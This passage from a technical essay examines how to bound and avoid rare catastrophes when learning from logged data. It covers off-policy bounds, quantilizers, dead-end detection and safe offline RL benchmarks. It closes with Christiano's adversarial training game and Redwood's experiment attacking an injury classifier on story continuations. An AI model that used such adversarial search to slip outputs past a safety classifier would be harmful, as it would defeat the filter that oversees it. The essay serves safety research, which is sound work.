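| 1% | 8,600 | More than 300,000 |

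With 3,640 logged requests and a permitted rate of 5%, the operator could always certify a policy using the bound from failures, and the chosen policies had an average quality of 0.607. Using the bound from successes, the operator could almost never certify one and so fell back on a reference policy with a quality of about 0.305.

The arithmetic applies to any event that either happens or doesn't, even though a cost overrun on 1% of requests is very different from a catastrophe and the theory covers one decision at a time. In the best case, with the margin γ a fixed fraction of u, each tenfold reduction in the permitted rate requires a log ten times larger.

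### Bounds on the whole distribution of returns

Some methods bound every property of a policy's results at once. Chandak, Niekum and colleagues (2021), in *Universal Off-Policy Evaluation*, estimate the *cumulative distribution function* F(x), the probability that an episode's total reward is at most x. Their estimate is the average of w over the logged episodes, with w counted as 0 for episodes that earned more than x. They calculate a confidence interval for F at several values of x and join these into a band, using the fact that F never decreases. The true curve lies inside the band with probability at least 1 − δ. To bound the mean, a percentile or the conditional value at risk (CVaR), they find the curves within the band that make it largest and smallest. All these bounds hold whenever the true curve is inside the band.

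Such a band describes only rewards, and the robot earns 1.0 whether or not it hits someone. To bound the catastrophe probability with the band, designers first have to make the reward reflect catastrophes. If they give catastrophic transcripts a reward of −1, as Christiano does in training, and all other transcripts at least 0, then the catastrophe probability is the value of F just below 0.

Chandak and colleagues tested the method on a simulator of type 1 diabetes, a recommender system and a gridworld. Its bounds on the mean were competitive with those of a method built only for the mean, and its bounds on the variance often needed a tenth of the data that a specialised method needed. Bounds on the variance and CVaR, which depend heavily on extreme values, took more data to tighten than bounds on the median.

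Huang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Policy Risk Assessment in Contextual Bandits*, prove how quickly the error in such an estimate shrinks. (In a contextual bandit, each episode is a single decision based on some information about the situation.) With probability at least 1 − δ, the estimated curve is nowhere further from the true one than

4W·ln(4/δ)/n + 2·√(2V·ln(4/δ)/n)

where W is the largest weight and V the average squared weight. For large n, the error is therefore of order 1/√n. The same holds for any measure of risk that changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the curve. For rewards between 0 and 1, that multiple is 1 for the mean and 1/α for the average over the worst share α of episodes. At α = 1%, an error of 0.001 in the curve can become an error of 0.1.

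An error of order 1/√n is small enough for typical rewards but much too large for rare events. For the always-fast policy, W and V are both 100 and the formula gives an error of 0.77, so the log barely constrains any probability. Even with data from the target policy, where every weight is 1, the classical bound of this kind needs about 1.8 trillion episodes to reach an error of one in a million, while counting harmless episodes needs 3 million.

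The difference comes from requiring the same accuracy along the whole curve. A 0-or-1 outcome with probability p has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)), which is 0.5 when p is a half and 0.001 when p is one in a million. A uniform bound must be wide enough for the middle of the curve, where sampling error is greatest, so it is equally wide in the tail. *Off-Policy Risk Assessment in Markov Decision Processes*, by Huang, Liu and colleagues (2022), proves that no method can shrink the largest error along the curve faster than 1/√n in general. This doesn't rule out a much smaller error at one point in the tail.

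*Pessimistic Risk-Aware Policy Learning in Contextual Bandits* (2026) replaces the largest weight with quantities calculated from the data, so the bound still applies when the weights are unbounded. This helps with poor coverage, but the error still shrinks as 1/√n.

### Longer episodes

With many decisions per episode, each weight is a product of many ratios and becomes unmanageable. When the target policy is deterministic, an episode has weight 0 if the behaviour policy chose a different action at even one step.

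A *doubly robust* estimator reduces the problem by using a model of the environment as well as the log. It starts with the model's prediction for the target policy, then uses the weighted episodes only to correct the model's errors. If the model is good, the corrections are small and large weights distort the estimate less. In bandit experiments, Huang and colleagues found that this method needed about a tenth as much data as importance sampling on one dataset. On another, where the model was poor at first, it did worse than importance sampling until there was more data. The later paper extends the method to 200-step episodes in a cliff-walking task and a diabetes simulator, where the method again had lower errors than importance sampling.

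Neither environment tests a log that contains no catastrophes, which is the case that matters most for estimating their probability. A model fitted to such a log is likely to predict no catastrophes. If so, the logged episodes would contain no prediction errors to correct by weighting, and the doubly robust estimate would be 0, like the importance sampling estimate.

*Reliable Off-policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Gao and Zha, 2020) avoids the long products by weighting each state by how often the target policy visits it relative to the behaviour policy. For the robot that rings or knocks at 20 doors, the weight of a whole episode can exceed a million. But both policies visit the same doors equally often, so every state has a weight of 1 and only the ratio for the current action, at most 2, remains. The method assumes that the state includes everything that affects what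 happens next, so if the robot's brakes wear a little at each door, the state must record that wear.

Irpan, Rao and colleagues (2019), in *Off-Policy Evaluation via Off-Policy Classification*, avoid weights altogether. They consider tasks that end in success or failure, and call an action catastrophic if even the best possible policy could no longer succeed after it. Dropping an object for good would count, so this is a much lower bar than Christiano's. Let T be the number of steps, ε the average chance per step that the policy makes its first catastrophic choice, and η the largest chance that bad luck makes success impossible after an acceptable choice. Then

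failure probability ≤ T·(ε + η)

For an episode of 100 steps, a failure probability of one in a million requires ε + η to be at most one in 100 million.

Estimating ε is the hard part, because a failed episode doesn't show which action ruined it. A successful episode can't contain a catastrophic action, so Irpan and colleagues score a policy by how much higher its value estimates are for actions in successful episodes than for actions in the log as a whole. They admit that this relies on a strong assumption, that errors on logged states are a fair guide to errors on the states the policy would visit. The score ranked policies better than the alternatives they tried, including for robot-grasping policies trained in simulation and judged on real-world data.

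When the log contains no failures, the score can't even rank policies, which is a more modest aim than bounding. Every logged episode is then successful, so the two averages are equal and every policy scores 0.

### When the environment may have changed

All these bounds assume that the test environment is the one that produced the log. If designers can put a limit on how much the environment may have changed, they can widen the bounds to match. Chandak and colleagues assume that the curve F shifts by no more than a fixed amount at any point, and widen their band by that amount on each side. As with total variation, an allowance of 0.01 barely affects the bound on reward but is much larger than a small bound on catastrophe probability.

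Wang and colleagues consider every environment within a chosen distance of the logged one and calculate the target policy's lowest and highest reward among them. Their example is a medicine tested on young, healthy people and later given to the elderly. They use the *Wasserstein distance*, which measures how much probability has to move and how far. It makes sense even for outcomes that never occurred in the log, where a density ratio would be infinite.

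That is an advantage for catastrophes, but it also stops the bound from falling below a certain level. Suppose a collision is at distance 1 from an ordinary trip and the permitted distance is 0.001. In the worst environment in the set, one trip in a thousand can then end in a collision, even if the log contains a billion harmless trips. To certify a probability of one in a million, designers would have to justify a permitted distance of at most one in a million. They could also define collisions as further away, but they would then have to justify that choice instead.

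### When the log has no relevant episodes

If a log contains no fast trips, designers can derive a bound for the fast route only by assuming some link between that route and the logged data.

One option is to assume a partial model of the environment. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the log to put a range around each transition probability, so that the true environment lies within the ranges with high probability. It then blocks actions that could break the safety requirement. Other shielding methods assume that someone supplies the safety-relevant part of the environment exactly, an assumption the paper calls generally unrealistic. Ranges are a sensible improvement, but the data alone can't narrow the range for an action that nobody has tried.

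With extreme value theory, one can instead assume that the tail of a distribution follows a regular pattern beyond the worst cases on record. Tan, Blanchet and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Estimation of Treatment Effects in Extreme and Unobserved Data*, use this approach to estimate what an intervention does in events such as extreme weather, which may be scarce in the data.

Designers could try this if catastrophes are extreme values of something the log measures. Suppose 1% of trips exceed a severity of 10 on some scale, and a severity of 1,000 is a catastrophe. If each doubling of severity makes trips that severe four times rarer, the catastrophe probability is one in a million. If each doubling makes them only twice as rare, it is one in 10,000. Designers have to determine which pattern holds from the few severe trips in the log, and the pattern has to continue to severities about a hundred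 times higher. The method can't predict a catastrophe that has no milder versions, such as a software fault that has no effect until it disables the brakes.

Designers who can still influence what goes into the log have better options. *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation* (2026) describes how to choose which states and actions to query to estimate the average of a policy's worst results. The method requires new queries, so it can't help with a finished log. The paper also notes that if results below the maximum are rarer than the tail under study, that average moves exactly with the ordinary mean, and choosing queries specially for the tail gains nothing. This applies to a single rare catastrophe among otherwise perfect episodes.

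*Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (Douglas, Persson and Provost, 2026) studies how to choose the behaviour policy. It finds a trade-off between concentrating on high-reward actions, which makes the estimates less variable, and covering everything the target policy might do. Covering dangerous actions can also cause catastrophes if the logged episodes are real. If the robot had taken the fast route on half of its 10,000 trips, the upper bound on that route's catastrophe probability would typically have been about 0.2% instead of 3%, but the robot would have run over about five people.

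## Learning from logs that show few or no catastrophes

Few designers would let five people be injured to get a tighter bound, so logs from real use tend to contain few catastrophes or none. The learner then has to use other information to avoid catastrophes. Some logs contain only rewards, some also record how each episode ended, and sometimes the designers can add a written rule about what must not happen.

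### Pessimism and the survival instinct

*Pessimism*, which assigns low value to actions with little data, needs no labels. A simple form subtracts β/√n from an action's estimated value, where n is how often the action appears in the log and β sets how cautious the learner is. With β = 3, the robot's fast route scores 1.0 − 0.3 = 0.70 after 100 logged trips, and the slow route scores 0.8 − 0.03 = 0.77 after 9,900. The learner picks the slow route without any information about collisions.

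This is partly an accident. If the log held 10,000 trips on each route, both penalties would be 0.03 and the fast route would score higher, 0.97 to 0.77, even though about ten of those trips would have ended in a collision. Pessimism keeps a learner away from actions that are rare in the log, which helps only if whoever produced the log was already avoiding dangerous actions.

The people who produce logs often avoid catastrophes, and this can affect what an agent learns more than the reward does. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained agents on deliberately wrong rewards: zero for everything, random numbers, or the true reward with its sign reversed. In one task, a simulated robot must hop forward as fast as possible without falling. Agents trained on the wrong rewards often did much better than the policy that produced the log, and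 in a few cases better than agents trained on the true reward. They also stayed upright for longer, although none of the wrong rewards encourages that.

A small grid world in which an agent has to reach a key and avoid lava shows why. Logged episodes end early if the agent touches lava and otherwise run to their full length. A pessimistic learner gives the lowest possible value to anything after an episode's record ends, so it prefers the long episodes, which tend to end near the key. An agent that only copies the logged actions fails because it doesn't consider where they lead. Li and colleagues call the preference for staying inside the data a *survival instinct*.

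The effect depends on how the log represents failure. For the hopping robot, the researchers removed the final step of each fall before training on wrong rewards. If they had kept that step and marked it as terminal, with no reward or penalty afterward, a learner whose rewards were all zero would have had no reason to prefer standing to falling.

Li and colleagues prove that a pessimistic learner approximately solves a constrained problem that nobody gave it:

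maximise R̃(π) subject to U(π) = 0

Here R̃ is the expected return according to the logged rewards, right or wrong, and U is the expected (discounted) number of times the policy takes an action that the data distribution never contains. The resulting policy is close to the best by the *true* reward under three conditions:

- The data distribution covers everything the best policy would do.
- The algorithm is pessimistic enough.
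- The data have a *positive bias*, meaning that any policy that stays inside the data and scores well by the wrong reward also scores well by the true one.

The last condition fails for halfcheetah, a simulated running animal. Every episode in its logs lasts 1,000 steps, so length does not indicate quality. Agents trained on wrong rewards mostly did no better than the behaviour policy or a copy of it. Logs from an expert were an exception, because staying close to an expert is good whatever the reward. Logs that mixed many behaviour policies also caused problems, because an agent could stay inside the data in many ways, some of them bad. More varied data can therefore make an agent trained on a poor reward perform worse, contrary to the usual advice to collect as much variety as possible.

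A second theorem matters more for catastrophes. If the data distribution covers only safe states, and some policy can stay inside it, then a sufficiently pessimistic learner will, with high probability, visit only safe states, whatever the rewards are. Li and colleagues consider the requirement on the data mild because designers can delete unsafe states from a log, but what they delete matters a lot when catastrophes are rare.

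Suppose a log has 10,000 fast trips, ten of which ended in collisions. If the designers delete those ten trips, the log contains 9,990 harmless ones and no evidence that the route is dangerous. If they delete only what follows each impact, the learner can still estimate that one fast trip in a thousand leads to a state with no data. The penalty for reaching that state then works like the collision penalty M and must exceed 200 to keep the robot on the slow route. Neither kind of deletion changes the original log, which has 100 fast trips and no collisions, even though fast trips can still end in collisions.

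### Sampling from the best logged behaviour

Unlike pessimism, a *quantilizer* gives designers a figure for the new policy's catastrophe probability in terms of the old policy's. Jessica Taylor proposed it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) as an alternative to agents that always take the highest-scoring action. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) illustrates the danger of such agents with one that has to make money on the stock market, regardless of whether it causes a crash.

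A quantilizer starts from a base distribution of actions, such as the behaviour policy. It ranks the actions by the visible reward and draws at random from the best fraction q, keeping their relative frequencies. No action becomes more than 1/q times likelier than it was. This is a limit on the density ratio with B = 1/q, so

C_quantilizer ≤ C_base / q

Nobody needs to know which actions are dangerous for this to hold, so it covers harms that the designers never thought of.

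With q = 0.01, the quantilizer's catastrophe probability is at most 100 times the behaviour policy's. The robot's behaviour policy has a catastrophe probability of 1 in 100,000, so the bound is 1 in 1,000. The best 1% of logged behaviour is exactly the fast trips, so the quantilizer always takes the fast route and its catastrophe probability equals this bound.

| Fraction sampled (q) | Share of fast trips | Test-time reward | Catastrophe probability | Bound |
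|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the behaviour policy) | 1% | 0.802 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 0.1 | 10% | 0.82 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.01 | 100% | 1.0 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

The robot is a worst case because its highest-reward trips are also its only dangerous ones. If collisions were equally likely on both routes, quantilizing would not change the catastrophe probability.

In practice, designers have to estimate C_base from the log. The robot's 10,000 harmless trips give a 95% upper bound of about 0.03%, and multiplying by 100 gives a bound of 3% for the quantilizer, the same as the bound from the 100 fast trips alone. The two bounds agree because a quantilizer with q = 0.01 keeps only a hundredth of the logged behaviour and so can rely on only a hundredth of the evidence. For the same reason, bounding the quantilizer's catastrophe probability at one in a million still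 requires about 300 million episodes without a catastrophe.

Quantilization is only as safe as the people or policies it samples from. *When to use quantilization* defends relying on them by arguing that a teacher may forget to include some failures in the reward function, but shouldn't leave out mistakes that the teacher often makes. This seems reasonable for frequent mistakes, but it doesn't cover a catastrophe with a base rate of one in 100,000, which a teacher could easily go a whole career without causing.

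Long episodes also weaken the bound, because an agent that quantilizes at every step can multiply an episode's probability by up to 1/q per step. Designers can avoid this by drawing one whole plan per episode. They can also use the method in *Quantilal control for finite MDPs*, which extends quantilization to multi-step problems by adding a penalty term to the reward and finds the policy in polynomial time.

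### Learning from recorded deaths

Fatemi and colleagues use the bad outcomes in hospital records to learn which treatments to avoid. They consider this more realistic than finding the best treatment, because doctors have never tried most of the possible sequences of treatments.

They train two value functions on the same records. One earns −1 when the patient dies and 0 otherwise. The other earns +1 when the patient recovers and 0 otherwise. Neither discounts the future. Write Q_D(s, a) for the best achievable value of the death function after giving treatment a in state s. Then

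−Q_D(s, a) = P(dead end next) + P(death next) + P(death later through bad luck, despite the best possible care)

This makes −Q_D the *minimum* probability of death after treatment a. The smallest value of −Q_D over the available treatments is m(s), the lowest catastrophe probability that any policy can achieve from s. In a dead-end state, −Q_D is 1 for every treatment, and the recovery function should be 0, which serves as a check.

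The minimum death probability can greatly understate the risk under a real policy because it assumes perfect care from the next step on. A treatment with a minimum of 5% could still kill half of the patients if later care is poor. Fatemi and colleagues note that deep reinforcement learning tends to overestimate values, which also makes the estimated risk too low, so the model misses dangerous states more often and raises fewer false alarms.

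Their rule for avoiding treatments limits how often a policy may choose each one:

π(a|s) ≤ 1 + Q_D(s, a)

The rule limits a treatment with a minimum death probability of 80% to at most 20% of choices. If the only other treatment has a minimum death probability of 10%, the rule limits it to 90% of choices, so a policy that followed the rule literally would have to give the worse treatment to at least a tenth of patients. When catastrophes are rare, the rule hardly restricts anything. The robot, for example, could take the fast route on 99.9% of its trips.

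In their experiments, Fatemi and colleagues used thresholds to raise warnings instead. The data covered 19,611 intensive-care patients with sepsis, of whom 1,881 died. The records contained 44 measurements for every four hours, along with one of 25 treatments combining five levels of intravenous fluid with five levels of vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). They raised a red flag on a state when the median estimates across all treatments put the minimum probability of death at 25% or more and the chance of recovery at 75% or less.

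They tested the flags on 2,660 survivors and 282 patients who died. Twenty-four hours before death, the method flagged more than 12% of the treatments given to patients who died, with a false-positive rate of 0.6%. About 32.6% of the patients who died kept a red flag for more than eight hours, compared with 0.5% of survivors. That is roughly 92 patients who died and 13 who survived, so about seven in eight patients with a flag lasting that long died.

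Fatemi and colleagues also argue that the treatments contributed to some of the deaths. The estimated values fell sharply four to eight hours before the first flag, just as doctors sharply increased drugs and fluids, and the method rated other available treatments as safer. But doctors give stronger treatment to patients who look worse, and they may see signs that the records leave out. The researchers reply that survivors and non-survivors had similar severity scores up to that point, which makes the argument more plausible but can't rule out differences that nobody recorded. Nobody has tried the suggested treatments on patients, and the researchers had not tested the method on another hospital's data. They also warn that a red flag does not prove a patient has reached a dead end.

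The method needs many recorded deaths. Almost 10% of these patients died, and the researchers still added extra copies of the final steps before death to each training batch to make up for the imbalance. If only one patient in a million died, a log would have to cover almost two billion patients to include as many deaths.

### A written rule in place of logged violations

Sometimes the log contains no violations, but the designers can describe one in words. In *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline*, Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2026) use such a description to generate the missing experience. In their example of the problem, operators stop a robot whenever it is about to hit something. The last recorded state is safe, but the robot's momentum would have carried it into the obstacle. An algorithm that treats every logged state as equally safe learns nothing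 from the operators' intervention.

Their method, PROCO, works as follows:

1. It trains several models on the log to predict the next state from the current state and action.
2. A language model gets a description of the task and the safety rule, and writes a *cost function*, a piece of code that marks states as unsafe. Its instructions are to be stricter than the rule, so that states close to a violation also count.
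3. The researchers check the code. It must mark all of up to 100 unsafe examples, and the share of safe logged states that it marks must fall within a set range. If it fails, the language model gets the results and tries again.
4. Starting from logged states, PROCO simulates a few steps of the current policy with some random noise added. It keeps only the simulations that end in a violation.
5. It uses these to estimate which states are dead ends, and passes the estimates to an existing offline algorithm. The reward estimates still come from the original log.

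Step 5 repeatedly applies the update

Q(s, a) = (1 − γ)·h(s) + γ·max{ h(s), max_{s′} min_{a′} Q(s′, a′) }

where h is positive for unsafe states and negative for safe ones, and γ is a discount factor just below 1. The inner maximum takes the worst next state that any of the models predicts, and the minimum assumes the best action after that. A state where every action has a positive Q is a dead end.

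The discount factor limits how far ahead this method can detect a violation. If h is −1 for safe states and +1 for unsafe ones, a dead end whose violation is t steps away gets a value of at least −1 + 2γᵗ. This bound is positive for up to 68 steps at γ = 0.99, but only up to six at γ = 0.9. Model errors also build up over these steps. The strict cost function is used for this reason, because it moves the edge of the unsafe region closer to the dead-end states and shortens the simulations.

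Xue and colleagues prove that PROCO finds every dead end if a violation always follows within a fixed number of steps and the true dynamics are always among the models' predictions. They concede that models are rarely so accurate, and give a weaker guarantee that gets weaker still as model error grows. They also prove that adding PROCO never makes the original algorithm underestimate danger where it didn't already, but this doesn't bound the probability of a violation.

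They tested PROCO on 17 simulated robot tasks after deleting all violations from the logs, except the 100 examples per task for checking the code. One of the algorithms they added it to was FISOR, which normally learns to recognise dead ends from logged violations. FISOR stayed within the cost limit on 15 of the 17 tasks with PROCO and on none without it.

Keswani, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance*, ran FISOR on the full logs, including violations, for nine of the same tasks. Comparing the two sets of results shows how much the violations helped. A reward of 0 corresponds to the worst episode in the log and a reward of 1 to the best, and the costs are totals per episode.

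| FISOR's training data, nine tasks | Average reward | Average cost per episode |
|---|---|---|
| Full log, with violations | 0.33 | 3.9 |
| Log without violations | 0.53 | 125 |
| Log without violations, plus PROCO | 0.15 | 3.2 |

The runs come from different research groups, so small differences mean little, but without violations in the log, the cost rose on all nine tasks, about thirtyfold on average. The reward rose too, presumably because the quickest way to the goal often passes through the hazards. A log without violations can therefore produce a more dangerous policy than a log with many. PROCO brought the cost back down, but it earned less than half the reward that FISOR earned from the full log.

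This finding seems to contradict Li and colleagues, who also deleted violations from a set of robot logs and trained two ordinary pessimistic algorithms on the rest. They report generally low costs, except on tasks that involve circling, and results comparable to those of the best specialised methods. The findings may differ because Li and colleagues' algorithms penalise any path that eventually leaves the data, while several of those that Xue and colleagues tested mainly imitate logged actions. But Xue and colleagues also tried a method with deliberately cautious cost estimates, and it had the highest average cost. Li and colleagues call their results preliminary. Running both groups of algorithms on the same logs with violations removed would settle the matter, but nobody seems to have done this.

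PROCO also depends on its few unsafe examples. Safety was poor without the checks against logged data, and DeepSeek R1, one of the three language models tried, wrote less reliable cost functions than the other two. For catastrophes, the bigger problem is turning the rule into code. "Do not touch the obstacles" is easy to code when the state contains the distance to each obstacle, but "Do not do anything that could bring down the electricity grid" is hard to code, and the simulations can only produce violations that the code recognises.

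### Cost budgets and feasibility

Most offline safe methods assume that the log contains many violations. Some try to keep cost within a budget. CDT, for example, takes a target reward and a target cost as inputs, and CPQ penalises actions that look unsafe or unfamiliar. Others, including FISOR, estimate *feasibility*, which is whether any policy could still avoid a violation from the current state. A state that is infeasible but not yet unsafe is called a dead-end state.

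FOCAL, the new method from Keswani and colleagues, trains its policy to increase reward in states that look feasible and to reduce violations in those that don't. At each step, it generates several candidate actions, discards those that look infeasible and takes the remaining one with the highest estimated reward. It scores an unsafe state as +25 instead of +1, which extends the horizon from 68 to 324 steps at γ = 0.99.

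*Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) avoids discounting. Its method, MoViL, starts with all the states that are not in violation and repeatedly removes those from which no logged behaviour seems to lead back into the set. After many rounds, the remaining set approximates the states where the agent can stay safe indefinitely. The policy imitates the fifth of the low-cost episodes with the highest reward, much like a quantilizer with q = 0.2. If an action fails the safety check, the agent takes whichever of ten candidate actions has the lowest predicted cost.

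Both papers use the same 17 robot and driving tasks. The table gives averages over all 17, with costs divided by the cost limit, so a policy counts as "safe" if its cost is at most 1. LSPC (2025) and GSCO build safety constraints into the internal representation from which the policy generates its actions.

| Method | Reward, cost in Keswani and colleagues | Reward, cost in Wang and Zhang |
|---|---|---|
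| CDT | 0.43, 1.75 | 0.58, 1.29 |
| CPQ | 0.12, 2.61 | 0.12, 1.52 |
| LSPC | 0.51, 0.80 | 0.61, 0.99 |
| FISOR | 0.37, 0.18 | 0.41, 0.28 |
| GSCO | – | 0.47, 0.11 |
| FOCAL | 0.44, 0.45 | – |
| MoViL | – | 0.57, 0.03 |

The feasibility methods do better on cost, and MoViL gives up little reward for it. Comparing the columns is risky, however, because some of the figures probably come from an older paper with its own cost limit. Keswani and colleagues state a limit of 5 for these tasks, and Wang and Zhang state a limit of 10, yet both papers report the same reward and normalised cost for CPQ on five tasks. On four of those tasks the cost isn't zero, so dividing it by 5 and by 10 would give different results.

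A separate test by Wang and Zhang is more informative about catastrophes. They simulated a car steering around an obstacle, a problem simple enough to compute almost exactly which states are safe. MoViL's safe region overlapped with the true one by 99.3%, and FISOR's by 94.5%. But MoViL classed 0.42% of the doomed states as safe, compared with 0.00% for FISOR. FISOR's overlap was lower because it rejected 5.5% of the safe states. FISOR's errors would be preferable if the obstacle were a person.

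### What the benchmark scores measure

These papers call a policy safe if its *average* cost is within the limit. With a limit of 10 and a cost of 1 for each unsafe step, a robot that hit someone once on every trip would easily pass. Keswani and colleagues acknowledge that the standard test measures average cost, not safety at every step. Wang and Zhang define the probability of ever violating the constraint, which is the measure a designer worried about catastrophes needs, but they too report average cost.

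Under this rule, a method also gains nothing by being safer than the limit requires. On the driving tasks, FOCAL earned a reward of 0.35 at a normalised cost of 0.70, and FISOR earned 0.36 at 0.25. Both count as safe, though FOCAL's cost was almost three times as high and its reward was no higher.

Keswani and colleagues evaluate each training run on 20 test episodes, as do the other two 2026 papers. If none of the 20 has a violation, the 95% upper bound on the catastrophe probability is still about 14%. The always-fast robot would have no collisions in 20 trips 98% of the time.

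Each paper repeats training three times, which makes 60 episodes per task. If all 60 were free of catastrophes and came from a single policy, the bound would be about 5%. But they come from three policies, and training may occasionally produce a bad one. Three good runs out of three are consistent with up to 63% of training runs producing a bad policy.

With a limit of 10, one or two unsafe steps across all 60 episodes would still give a printed cost of 0.00, because the value is rounded down.

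Li and colleagues also question how much of a good score is due to the algorithm. If agents do well even when trained with a reward of zero, much of their performance comes from the log. To find out how much, Li and colleagues recommend training every method on wrong rewards as well. Reporting how many test episodes contained a violation would improve safety evaluation with even less work, since the researchers have already run those episodes.

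## Training on deliberately constructed catastrophes

PROCO has to generate its violations from a written rule and a learned model of the robot. Christiano's batch learner has an advantage, because its designers can submit constructed episodes to the oracle and train the learner on those that turn out to be catastrophic.

### The hardening loop

Christiano describes a way to "harden" any learning algorithm. For a batch learner, the designers do this before the test episodes:

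1. Run the agent in every possible environment and show each transcript to the oracle.
2. If a transcript is catastrophic, add it to the training data with a reward of −1, retrain the agent and go back to step 1.
3. Stop when a complete search finds no catastrophe.

The loop must end if the learner is competent, meaning that its total reward can fall only a limited amount behind that of the best policy in its class. The agent earns −1 for each catastrophic transcript, where a catastrophe-free policy would have earned at least 0. A competent learner can therefore produce only a finite number of catastrophes.

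Suppose each episode is a single choice between two actions, and the learner has 1,024 candidate policies, at least one of which is never catastrophic. The agent takes whichever action most of the remaining candidates would take. If that action is catastrophic, the learner drops every candidate that would have taken it, which is at least half of those remaining. This can happen at most ten times before only one candidate is left, so ten catastrophic examples are enough.

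Finding the examples is much harder than learning from them. If the environment can respond to each action in ten ways and an episode has 20 steps, there are 10²⁰ possible sequences of responses. A simulator running a million episodes per second would need about three million years for one pass through them, and each extra step would multiply that by ten. The search may find the early catastrophes quickly by chance, but the last pass must cover every sequence to establish that no catastrophes are left.

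### A game in place of the search

Christiano's more practical version replaces the exhaustive search with a second learner, B, which plays the part of the environment. Finding a system's failures and training on them is called *adversarial training*. His version is a game between B and the agent, A:

1. A and B take turns to move, which produces a transcript.
2. If the transcript is catastrophic, A gets −1 and B gets +1. Both learn from it, and B's count of failures goes back to zero.
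3. If the transcript is harmless, B gets −1 and its count of failures goes up by one.
4. When B has failed N times in a row, this round of training ends.

The payoffs discourage far-fetched scenes. If B makes pedestrians suddenly appear under the car's wheels, a good oracle will not mark the transcript as catastrophic, so B loses.

However, N failures in a row is weaker evidence than it sounds. If B can cause a catastrophe in one game in 100 and N is 100, B still has a 37% chance of failing 100 times in a row. Every catastrophe restarts the count and gives A another attempt, so even if A learned nothing, it would pass within five attempts about 90% of the time.

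A larger N makes the agent less likely to pass by luck, but it still tests the agent only against B. Christiano hopes B will be good enough that, if it can't produce a catastrophe, the real environment can't either. He also sees serious problems with the approach and doesn't think it can work on its own.

### Guessing where the danger lies

Jessica Taylor's idea, which *Online Learning 2* describes as a bandit problem, replaces B with a guess about which situations are dangerous. Each option in the bandit problem is a complete policy. For an input x, policy i earns a reward between 0 and b and has a catastrophic risk C(x, i) between 0 and 1. The learner's payoff is

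reward − C(x, i)/τ

where τ is the *risk tolerance*, a very small number. A τ of one in a million makes the penalty for a catastrophe one million.

The learner knows how often each input will occur in deployment, a distribution called p. Each policy also has a *risk distribution* q, which describes the inputs in the cases where that policy causes a catastrophe. The learner doesn't know q but has a guess, q̂. The guess must contain "a grain of truth", meaning that for every policy and every input

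q̂(x) ≥ q(x)/a

for some known number a. With a = 100, the guess can make a dangerous input up to 100 times too rare, but no rarer.

During the free exploration phase, the learner tries policies on inputs from p, from q̂ or from both, and observes their rewards and risks. The goal is to find, with probability at least 1 − δ, a policy for deployment whose average payoff is within ε of the best available.

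The obvious method draws inputs from p. With K policies, a standard bandit algorithm then needs a number of samples proportional to

K · (b + 1/τ)² · ln(1/δ) / ε²

The term 1/τ is there because a single catastrophe can change the payoff by that much. The alternative is to draw the dangerous inputs from q̂ instead, correct for their true frequency by multiplying each penalty by p(x)/q̂(x), and cap the result at a(b + ε). The number of samples is then proportional to

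K · (b + a(b + ε))² · ln(1/δ) / ε²

which doesn't depend on τ at all. For b = 1, ε = 0.1, a = 100 and τ = 10⁻⁶, the payoff's range shrinks from about a million to 111. The number of samples depends on the square of the range, so it falls by a factor of about 8 × 10⁷.

### Checking the proof

The proof shows that the cap can't mislead the learner here, even though capping usually makes an estimate of catastrophe probability too low.

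Suppose the learner picks policy j, whose capped payoff is within ε of the best. By assumption, some policy is free of catastrophes. Its payoff is at least 0, so j's capped payoff is above −ε. Since the reward is at most b, j's average capped penalty is below b + ε.

Now rewrite that average as one over the true risk distribution q. At each input, the capped penalty becomes the smaller of two numbers:

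(b + ε) · a · q̂(x)/q(x)  and  C_j/τ

where C_j is the policy's overall catastrophe probability in deployment. The grain-of-truth assumption keeps the first number at b + ε or more. If C_j/τ were also b + ε or more, the average would be too, which contradicts the previous step. So C_j/τ is below b + ε, the cap never takes effect for policy j, and its capped payoff equals its true payoff.

The posted theorem stops there. To conclude that j's true payoff is also within ε of the best, we must add that capping a penalty can't lower any policy's payoff, so the best capped payoff is at least as high as the best true payoff. With that step, the argument is sound. It also bounds the catastrophe probability at τ(b + ε), or 1.1 in a million with the numbers above.

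The improvement by a factor of 8 × 10⁷ is less impressive than it looks, because it is measured against a poor method. For ten policies and δ = 0.05, ignoring constant factors, the first bound gives about 3 × 10¹⁵ samples and the second about 4 × 10⁷. But a tester with no guess could count harmless episodes drawn from p. Showing that all ten policies have catastrophe probabilities below 1.1 in a million would take about five million episodes per policy. The total of 5 × 10⁷ is hardly more than the second bound.

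A commenter on the post suspected that the number of samples needn't grow with the square of a, because the target catastrophe probability is zero. A co-author agreed in a reply that the quadratic dependence was "almost certainly unnecessary" and said they hadn't tried very hard to reduce it.

The simplest case supports the commenter. If the input settles whether a policy causes a catastrophe, so that C is always 0 or 1, then any policy with nonzero risk must fail on at least a fraction 1/a of the inputs drawn from q̂. With a = 100, about 530 harmless samples per policy are enough to clear all ten policies. This is about 9,000 times fewer than counting episodes from p requires, and it is a fairer measure of how much a good guess helps.

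According to the post, though, a guess with a grain of truth for all policies and all inputs may be very difficult to find. A uniform guess over n inputs always contains a grain of truth, but a may then have to be as large as n, and for the 20-step episodes above, n is 10²⁰. A more confident guess that leaves out one real hazard breaks the assumption completely. If the robot's designers think of pedestrians and busy corners but not of crates falling off the robot, no number of staged trips will reveal the crates.

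### An experiment with violent stories

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tried adversarial training on a small language task at Christiano's suggestion. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix et al., 2022) describes the experiment. A language model reads three sentences of a story and writes the next one, and a second model, the classifier, is meant to filter out any continuation in which a character is injured. A "catastrophe" is an injury that gets past the classifier. Even a bruise or a cut counts, so these injuries are only stand-ins for real catastrophes, but the task resembles Christiano's model in requiring people to act as the oracle.

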